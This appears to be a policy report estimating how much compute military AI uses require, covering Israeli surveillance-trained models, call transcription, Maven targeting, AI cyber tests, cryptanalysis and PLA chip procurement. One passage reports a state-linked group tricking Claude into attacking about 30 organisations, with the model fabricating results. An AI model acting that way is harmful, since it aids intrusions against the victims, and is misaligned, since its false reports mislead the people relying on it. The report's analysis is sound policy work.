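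The best-documented military attempt to build a large language model comes from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the army set up a team to study the technology soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI refused to let the unit put its model on an internal, offline system. Existing models also handled only formal Arabic, not the spoken dialects in intercepted calls. After October 2023, reservists from technology companies provided expertise the unit lacked. One source said the unit had used 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance of Palestinians. Training was still under way in late 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had started using the model.

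+972 Magazine gives neither the size of the model nor the hardware. At two tokens per Arabic word, the collection comes to 200 billion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads all of it once would take an estimated:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 59,000 H100-hours, or 25 H100s for a hundred days. A model with 7 billion parameters would need a tenth of that.

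The unit would run out of text long before it ran out of chips. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on about 140 times as many tokens as the unit's 200 billion. A common rule of thumb calls for at least 20 training tokens per parameter, so 200 billion tokens suit a model with about 10 billion parameters. A model trained only on phone calls would also learn little about the rest of the world, so the unit probably had to add a lot of general text or start from an existing model.

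Transcribing the training text may have taken as much compute as training on it. If all 100 billion words came from conversations at 150 words a minute, they would fill 11 million hours of recordings. Software that transcribes 200 times faster than real time would need about 56,000 GPU-hours, almost the same as the training run above. A security source described even a casual call about meeting outside a school as "gold" for training, because spoken Arabic hardly exists in writing on the internet. A foreign developer with far more chips could not have obtained these recordings.

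### Adapting an open-weight model

A military that starts from an open-weight model doesn't have to repeat the training that covered grammar, geography and programming. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, so continuing its training on 200 billion Arabic tokens would take an estimated 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 31,000 H100-hours.

Training requires more chips for memory than for arithmetic. To adjust every parameter, training software typically stores about 16 bytes for each one, including its value and a record of recent corrections. DeepSeek-V3 would need 10.7 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 134 H100s. Those chips would finish the training in ten days. A smaller team can leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, as Inkawhich did with radar images. Two ordinary eight-chip servers may be enough for that.

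Fine-tuning on worked examples takes much less compute. Three passes through 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, such as intercepted messages paired with good reports, would take about 47 H100-hours. Reinforcement learning takes more because the model has to generate its own attempts at tasks. Sixteen attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, come to 32 billion tokens. Generating them would take about 6,700 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, and training on them would take another 5,000 at 40%.

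The table collects these estimates. The last column assumes the work is spread over a hundred days, and it ignores the memory minimum.

| Way to get a model | H100-hours | H100s for a hundred days |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model (10^26 FLOP) | 70 million | 29,000 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, four passes | 236,000 | 98 |
| The same, one pass | 59,000 | 25 |
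| Continue training DeepSeek-V3 on 200 billion tokens | 31,000 | 13 |
| Adapt it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 tasks | 11,700 | 5 |
| Fine-tune it on 100,000 examples | 47 | 0.02 |
| Run it unchanged | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy can make even modest computing jobs difficult. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for its own data centres under a programme called AI Arsenal. The PLA presumably faces the same problem, so it couldn't use all the chips in China's commercial clouds for its most secret work.

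### Transcribing and summarising calls

A military that runs a model without training it needs enough memory to hold the model and enough computing speed for the workload. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 gigabytes and fits in one server with eight H200s. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs two such servers even at half a byte per parameter. Beyond this minimum, the number of chips depends on how much text the model processes and generates.

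Suppose an intelligence service intercepts a million calls an hour, each three minutes long. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that "a million calls an hour" was a saying inside Unit 8200 about a project to store Palestinians' calls in Microsoft's cloud. The calls contain 50,000 hours of speech. If one H100 transcribes 200 times faster than real time, the service needs:

50,000 ÷ 200 = 250 H100s

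A speed of 200 times real time is a cautious estimate for a large speech model. Nvidia's Parakeet, a small English model, has exceeded 3,000 times real time on a public benchmark, and at that speed the work would need only about 17 chips. Transcribing dialect from a bad phone line probably requires a larger, slower model.

Next, a language model with 37 billion active parameters summarises each transcript. With instructions, a call comes to about 1,000 tokens. The model writes 250 tokens in return, including the names, places and dates. A million calls an hour is 278 a second, so the service needs:

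- Reading: 278 × 1,000 × (7.4 × 10^10) ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 52 H100s
- Writing: 278 × 250 × (7.4 × 10^10) ÷ (0.10 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 52 H100s

The model reads four times as many tokens as it writes, but reading and writing take the same number of chips. The tokens it reads are all available at the start, so a chip can fetch each parameter from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. The model writes one token at a time, because each depends on those before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token.

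An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. A one-byte parameter needs two operations per token, so a chip generating a single text would run at less than 1% of its peak. To raise this, operators generate many texts at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. In theory, about 150 simultaneous texts would keep the chip fully busy. Utilization is lower in practice because the chip must also store and fetch separate data for each text, and because different tokens use different parameters in a model like DeepSeek-V3. The 10% of peak used here assumes that texts share fetches moderately well.

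The whole system needs about 350 H100s, and more at busy times of day. A million calls an hour would equal five calls a day from each of almost five million people. At the same rate, calls from Taiwan's 23 million people would require about 1,700 H100s.

The service could avoid most of the summarising by sorting the calls first. A model with a billion parameters could process every transcript on one or two H100s and pass the most interesting 5% to the large model, which would then need about five chips. Transcription is harder to avoid because software can't search calls by meaning until they are transcribed, although a service can use phone numbers to select which calls to transcribe.

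Transcribing old recordings adds a one-off computing load. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were calls, transcribing it at the same speed would take a million GPU-hours, or about 420 GPUs running for a hundred days.

### Agents that run all day

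A software agent is a language model that plans its own steps, uses programs and reads the results. It needs more compute than a single request because it keeps working. An intelligence service might assign one agent to each suspect, ship or enemy unit. Each agent might, for example, run the 37-billion-parameter model around the clock, reading 200 new tokens and writing 20 every second.

The cost of a token also depends on the context, which is the earlier text that the model takes into account. For DeepSeek-V3, every token in the context adds roughly 5 million FLOP to the cost of each new one. With a context of 10,000 tokens, the cost per new token is:

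7.4 × 10^10 + (5 × 10^6) × 10,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP

At 40% utilisation for reading and 10% for writing, one agent occupies about 0.09 of an H100. The table scales this up. Its last column uses the hypothetical frontier model with 450 billion active parameters and assumes the same extra compute for context.

| Agents running at once | 37 billion parameters, context of 10,000 tokens | 37 billion parameters, context of 100,000 tokens | 450 billion parameters, context of 10,000 tokens |
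|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 | 410 | 670 |
| 10,000 | 880 | 4,100 | 6,700 |
| 100,000 | 8,800 | 41,000 | 67,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 88,000 | 410,000 | 670,000 |

Demand passes 10,000 H100s at about 114,000 agents with the smaller model and short context, 25,000 agents with the long context, and 15,000 agents with the frontier-sized model. A million agents using the frontier-sized model would take most of the capacity OpenAI used to serve a billion people at the end of 2025. These are the largest requirements of any military use covered here, and the only ones that clearly exceed what it takes to train a frontier model.

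The military could reduce these compute requirements by choosing more efficient models and running agents less often. Newer models, including GLM-5, attend to only some of the earlier tokens, which avoids most of the extra compute that long contexts require. Agents can also run only when an event triggers them. An agent that worked ten minutes a day would need less than a hundredth of the compute of one that ran all day.

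A military probably also could not use a million agents running around the clock. Each would write 1.7 million tokens a day, far more than any officer could read, so most of the output would have to go to other agents or trigger actions directly. Network defence and cyber attacks on many targets at once might work this way. For ordinary staff work, a few thousand agents at a time seems more realistic.

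### What the Pentagon runs

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil shows how quickly demand can grow. The department opened the platform in December 2025 to give its staff commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would supply a custom version of ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok became available to a workforce of 3 million in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026).

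About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. Mazol told a conference that 1.7 million had tried GenAI.mil by September 2026 and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The next day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the platform's whole history. The two figures are inconsistent, and Mazol's may have been out of date.

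The department doesn't publish its token counts, so its compute use can only be estimated. Suppose that the half million regular users make 20 requests a day and the other 1.2 million make two, that each request has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and that all the work falls within ten hours. The frontier-sized model would then need about 3,100 H100s, and the 37-billion-parameter model about 260.

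Pentagon officials complain of a shortage of compute, even though a few thousand chips is not much for the United States. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said at the same conference, "We don't have the capacity." He wants staff to use models of the right size for each job to reduce running costs. Mazol said the shortage was of secure compute in particular. The department plans to offer frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too, and each of these needs its own hardware. A count of H100s may therefore understate what a military has to buy, because it can't shift idle chips between networks as easily as a cloud company can.

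Employees had also created 100,000 agents on the platform by April. If each ran for ten minutes a day, about 700 would be active on average, and running them on the smaller model would take around 60 H100s. Actual use may be lighter. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a Pentagon official said that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official said that GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or an inbox, and complained of being unable to build agents, although others evidently could. Better integration with everyday software would raise demand for compute even if the model stayed the same.

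### The language model in Maven

Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Between those dates, the United States went to war with Iran. Stanley credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Reports differ on the language model's role in Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic’s Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, which includes Anthropic's Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps people use the other parts of the system. Detection models and military databases produce the possible targets, and much of that software is older than Claude. The two accounts are compatible if the Post was describing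 Maven as a whole. Defense One's is more useful for estimating compute because it separates the language model from the image detectors.

The language model's part of the targeting work could need little compute. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. If a frontier-sized model read 100,000 tokens about each target and wrote 5,000, it would need only one or two H100s. Planners also examine many targets they never strike and ask the same questions repeatedly, but even a hundred times as much work would need fewer than 200 H100s.

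Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That would cut staff time about a thousandfold, but the figures come from the company that sells the product.

Defense One concludes that planners were producing targets faster than people could verify them. During the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. More chips would make the verification problem worse unless the military also used them to check old records against new images.

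The Pentagon also changed its language models during this period. It moved its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers after a dispute over the contract terms Anthropic wanted against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Sankar said that Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the switch had no operational impact. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to play down the loss of Anthropic's models, since the Pentagon and Anthropic are in court. But if they are roughly right, Maven doesn't depend on any one frontier model. This doesn't prove that a much older model would be good enough, because most of the replacements were also frontier models.

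### Israeli and Chinese use

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen by March 2024 to almost 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The starting level is not public, so the increase could have been from a tenth of a chip to 20 chips or from 10 chips to 2,000. It still shows that a military can add capacity within months by renting from a cloud company. But the company can also withdraw service, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it cut off some of Unit 8200's services after the Guardian's report about the stored calls.

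The PLA is trying out Chinese models for similar work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe procurement notices in which one unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract information and draft documents.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China claimed to have used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is possible with about 55 H100s, assuming the model processed 1,000 tokens about each scenario and generated 100. It would need far fewer if it only set up the problem for a conventional simulation.

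However, speed is weak evidence of quality. Human planners working through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours would have about 17 seconds for each, so neither side of the comparison could have involved much thought. A useful test would compare the system's choices with the results of exercises or detailed simulations.

### Work that an older open model can do

Much of this work requires a fixed level of performance. This includes transcription, translation, sorting, searching, extracting names and drafting routine documents. Unit 8200 was using smaller language models to transcribe, translate and classify conversations before it finished its large model.

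The accuracy a model needs depends on how far its users tolerate mistakes. Sources told +972 Magazine that one model picks out Palestinians whose words suggest "troublemaking", and that officers choose people to arrest from growing lists. Intelligence sources said that accuracy was not necessarily as pressing an issue in the West Bank as the number of arrests the software made possible. An army that tolerates false accusations can manage with a weak model, but avoiding them would take a better model, more people to check its output, or both.

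It is less clear whether planning and analysis need a frontier model. An old model can summarise ten reports, but a stronger one is more likely to detect that two of them contradict each other, or to follow a fifty-step plan to the end. Evidence from Maven suggests that several current models can do this work. No public test has measured how much worse a two-year-old model would perform.

The advantage of the strongest model is clearest where an opponent is also improving, as in cyber operations. In cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, the second-best model may be useless.

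### Cyber operations

The best comparison of open and closed models comes from a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the test. The "closed" column gives the results for the leading American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe outcome on 41 recent software flaws | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
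| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The closed models ran with their safeguards off during testing, so an ordinary customer would get less from them. Ten attempts is also a small sample.

Using extra compute to run more attempts can close part of the gap on the simulated network. If each of Kimi K3's attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time, which matches the success rate of the best closed models on a single attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one attempt on a similar simulation at about £65 in March, so ten thousand would cost about £650,000. But a real defender may notice the first failed attempt and block later ones, and the Centre found that attacks by current models were noisy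 and fairly easy to detect.

Repeated attempts may not help at all on the 41 software flaws. A model with no successes might have a small chance on each attempt, or might lack a skill the task requires. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model with a true success rate of 7% per flaw would still score zero about one time in twenty.

A weaker model may be enough to attack badly defended networks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and software without the latest updates. Against well-defended military networks, a weaker model's usefulness depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws. Epoch AI measured open-weight models as six to seven months behind frontier models. An attacker using an open-weight model will therefore usually be too late if defenders use a frontier model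 to find a flaw and repair it within three months, but will have several months to exploit the flaw if the repair takes a year.

An attacker can also avoid the problem by using someone else's frontier model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, that had tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also invented results, so the operators had to check them. The group didn't need a large supply of chips, so chip controls could not have stopped it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to restrict the models themselves by requiring Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

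### Cryptanalysis and the cost of HAWK

Anthropic's work on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, shows what the computing for a difficult intellectual task can cost. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time, had found a way to weaken HAWK significantly. The model worked for about 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of computing at customer prices. The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026) adds that a researcher who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography gave occasional guidance on managing the project.

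The result did not put anyone's data at risk, because no production system used HAWK and attacks on its larger versions remained impractical. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack ran in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version. According to the post, the finding still mattered because the remedy makes HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was the whole reason to choose it. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

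At $1.50 per H100-hour, $100,000 would rent about 67,000 H100-hours, or about 1,100 chips for 60 hours. The compute actually used was probably much lower, because customer prices include Anthropic's profit and its other costs. Even the upper estimate is less than a thousandth of the compute for a frontier training run. An intelligence service that had the model could do the same work in four weeks with only 100 H100s.

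A second project, on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES, also cost roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic. The model made that discovery without human intervention. A service could fund a thousand such projects for the price of one frontier training run, about $100 million. Anthropic did not publish the cost of its unsuccessful attempts, so the average cost of a useful result could be several times higher.

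It is not known whether a weaker model could have done this at a higher cost. According to the cryptography post, the attack combines known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics, which suggests that a later open-weight model might manage it. By then, the designers of any vulnerable scheme would probably have replaced it. But an intelligence service can store encrypted messages for years and read them when its models improve, so a delay of six months or even two years may not matter much for old secrets.

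## Chinese military chip orders set against China's supply

If most military AI needs only tens or hundreds of chips, the PLA's orders should be small. Researchers can check this because the PLA publishes many of its unclassified tenders. Most orders whose size they have reported are for a few chips or servers, and even the largest known cluster is far too small for a frontier training run. China's total chip supply could fill such orders many thousands of times over. Whether the PLA could also run a very large project depends on how much of that supply it can claim.

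### Orders from PLA units

The earliest detailed count covers 2020, two years before the US controls on AI chips. *Silicon Twist*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 97 AI chips in 24 public contracts from PLA units and state-owned defence companies, or about four per contract. American companies designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese chips.

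WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on a much larger sample of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, found more than 540 records that name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Requests for each model continued after the United States banned it.

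The largest contract in the WireScreen report is for a cluster of 474 linked servers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. It cost 396 million yuan (about $55 million), or 835,000 yuan per server, enough for eight A100s at recent Chinese prices. If every server had eight, the cluster would contain about 3,800 A100s, with the computing power of roughly 1,200 H100s. If many of the servers contain only ordinary processors, its computing power is much lower.

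The buyers included units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyber attacks and plan war games, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The Cyberspace Force bought more American AI hardware than any other branch. In January 2024, one of its units in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. At eight chips per server, that would be 32 A100s, equivalent to about ten H100s. Password cracking doesn't need fast links between chips, because each chip can test a different set of passwords.

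In more recent CSET work that describes individual requests in more detail, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. The sixteen H100s mentioned earlier were for a laboratory that wanted to combine its electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two open-weight language models, of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model would fit in the memory of two H100s at two bytes per parameter, so sixteen would leave plenty for other work.

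Another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Only 18 servers with 64 cores each would provide that much computing time in a year.

Other notices describe what the PLA wants to do with DeepSeek's models. One covers a command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles, another covers a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions, and a third concerns propaganda and "psychological attack". One server with eight H200s can hold a full-sized DeepSeek model, so units could begin all these projects with very little hardware. McFaul and Bresnick have promised a fuller study of the PLA's compute requests.

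Even the PLA's highest command, the Central Military Commission, places small orders. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that in January 2025 the commission's logistics department announced plans to buy a single server with eight H100s.

### Universities and rented chips

Universities, which do much of China's military research, buy chips in even smaller quantities. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 report by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), an average of about $30,000 each.

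Some of these records state civilian purposes. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications platform, and Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS plausibly argues that academic status can hide military connections, but the 56 chips are not a count of PLA purchases.

The military connection is stronger at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites. It bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.

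Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001. It still bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026, according to procurement records reported by Baptista (2026) in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The chips together cost 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 each, roughly double the usual price.

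The same university also rents chips. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each worth about 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s, to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning. If each contract covers one server, the price is:

441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 5,110 hours) ≈ 10.8 yuan, or $1.52, per H200-hour

Large Western buyers paid about the same for an H100-hour in 2025. At this rate, the university could rent an H200 for four and a half years for what the management school paid to buy one. The controls seem to have made new chips expensive to buy, but not made chips already in data centres expensive to use. Two contracts are weak evidence about a whole market, though, and the records do not show where the rented servers are.

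PLA units also rent chips, so they can use large numbers of them without ordering any. The Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a Chinese computing company, a 20 million yuan contract for GPU time. At 10.8 yuan per H200-hour, that would buy 1.85 million hours, or about 210 chips running for a year. That is about two-thirds of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3.

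| Study | Period | Sample | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2020 | 24 contracts | 97 AI chips |
| WireScreen | 2019–2025 | over 3,800 records | over 540 records naming a chip model |
| McFaul and Bresnick | 2023–2026 | thousands of AI-related documents | hundreds of requests for advanced US hardware |
| C4ADS | July 2025–January 2026 | contracts of universities and institutes | 56 restricted chips |
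| Baptista | 2026 | 26 records | purchases of one to four chips; rentals of 8 to 24 |

### Adding up the orders

A generous estimate of everything in the WireScreen records might assume that each record is for sixteen chips, as in the laboratory's request. An A100 or A800 has 0.315 times the speed of an H100, and an H800 matches it. Suppose the other 218 or so records are for chips like the V100, at 0.126. With the 474-node cluster added as 1,200 H100s, the total is:

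16 × (247 × 0.315 + 75 × 1 + 218 × 0.126) + 1,200 ≈ 4,100 H100s

These chips would more than cover the 640 H100s estimated earlier for a heavy user of satellite imagery, the 480 for radar simulation and the 350 for processing a million phone calls an hour. The orders therefore fit the estimates for specialised uses. All of the reported orders are far too small for a hundred thousand agents or a frontier training run.

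Both sides of the policy debate read too much into these numbers. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA. But the records only show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, not that the chips arrived, as both The New York Times and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* point out. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that advanced AI systems run on 100,000 chips or more, far above what the PLA requested. That comparison is fair for a frontier developer, but a laboratory working on jamming can do useful work with eight chips.

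Rizzo also said that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down the orders, but PLA units do buy Huawei hardware too. Still, they keep asking for Nvidia's chips, probably in part because of software. Most AI programs and many scientific simulations already run on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a small team may not want to rewrite them for Huawei's chips.

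The records also have large gaps:

- **Secret purchases.** The most sensitive programmes do not advertise. Probasco and colleagues also had only public requests to work with.
- **Failed and repeated tenders.** The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which serves the Cyberspace Force, had to relist some requests after suppliers failed to fill them. Counting each notice as a purchase would overstate the total.
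- **Disguised hardware.** American chips often sit inside servers with Chinese brand names, according to Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*.
- **Civilian clouds.** A contractor can do military work on a commercial company's chips without mentioning them in a tender.

The civilian cloud may be the biggest gap. In November 2026, Reuters identified more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The projects include regional cloud centres and ventures backed by local governments, and the total covers plans, buildings and power systems as well as chips, according to *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). Half that money would buy about 26,000 H200s at the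 price Northwestern Polytechnical paid, over six times the generous estimate for all the PLA's visible orders.

A small order can also mean that the buyer could not get more. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took roughly this view in its annual report on 18 November 2026. It found that the PLA was trying to evade US export controls to obtain chips for "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for bringing AI into weapons, command and logistics (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). It concluded that the gap in compute is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026). But the commission was comparing China with the United States, and China can be far behind the United States and still have plenty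 of chips for its army.

### How much compute China has

Published estimates express China's total chip supply in H100 equivalents. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, counting chips from all identified sources. About 1.8 million were in China, and Chinese companies rented the rest abroad.

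ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached the same total by estimating how much work the chips do. Running models for all of China's users takes about 237,000 H100 equivalents at any moment, which means about 431,000 installed chips if they are busy 55% of the time. Training adds another 128,000. The article then assumes that only a fifth of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, since many chips are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run:

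(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The close match is weak evidence, because the result depends largely on the last assumption. The total would be 5.6 million if 10% of the fleet were working and 1.9 million if 30% were.

An official Chinese figure is a slightly better check. A government speech, which a reader of the first ChinaTalk article pointed out, put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals the compute of about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's count for chips inside the country.

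The total for late 2026 must also include this year's production and imports. The last column of the table gives rough additions for 2026.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents, to the end of 2025 or early 2026 | 90% range | Added during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 880,000 (Huawei only) |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | about 80,000 |
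| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 240,000 (assumed) |
| **Total in China** | **2.0 million** | | **1.2 million** |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | unknown |

The ChinaTalk figure depends on company shipment reports and on the method of converting Chinese chips into H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Huawei has relied partly on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a version with slower memory, better suited to processing input text than to generating output. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so the chips probably achieve less in practice than their peak speeds suggest.

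**Legal imports** are the easiest to estimate, because the sellers publish accounts. But chip counts can mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. That is over three times ChinaTalk's figure of 1.4 million H100 equivalents for roughly the same sources. Much of the difference comes from the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed for China. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100s. The addition for 2026 assumes that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the third quarter were of H200s at $30,000 each.

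**Smuggled chips.** The two main estimates of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 are ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100 equivalents and the 660,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more chips and that a larger share were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, so the estimate depends mostly on how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of it.

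Trade statistics support a large figure. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The table's 240,000 for 2026 is a guess. It is half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, because police have broken up several large operations.

**Rented chips** are the least certain category, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates a minimum of 670,000 H100 equivalents from press reports and a maximum of 9 million, which is everything on the commercial market that American frontier developers were not using. King thinks the true figure is near the minimum. It may now be falling because of the US rule of November 2026 and because Nvidia has reportedly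 told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

The totals for chips in China add up to 3.2 million. Rounding down to 3 million allows for broken chips and new ones that are not yet running, though anything from 1.5 million to 5 million is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That share is about a million H100 equivalents, which is consistent with the table because the estimate also leaves out chips from the smaller Chinese chipmakers.

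### Calculating headroom

These supply figures make it possible to calculate headroom, here in H100s:

headroom = H100s the PLA can obtain ÷ H100s the use needs

Rented chips abroad do not count here, because US rules bar military users from them and the PLA would not send them secret data.

The four uses in the table span the range of the earlier estimates. Ten H100s are enough for a laboratory that trains radar detectors or signal classifiers. A thousand could serve a national centre for analysing imagery and intercepted calls. The frontier run performs 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. The agent fleet's 100,000 H100s could run about 1.1 million agents at once on a DeepSeek-sized model with a short context, or 150,000 on a frontier-sized model.

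| Use | H100s needed | First claim on all 3 million | 1% of them (30,000) | Visible orders only (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Analysis centre | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 4 |
| Frontier training run | 29,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Agent fleet | 100,000 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

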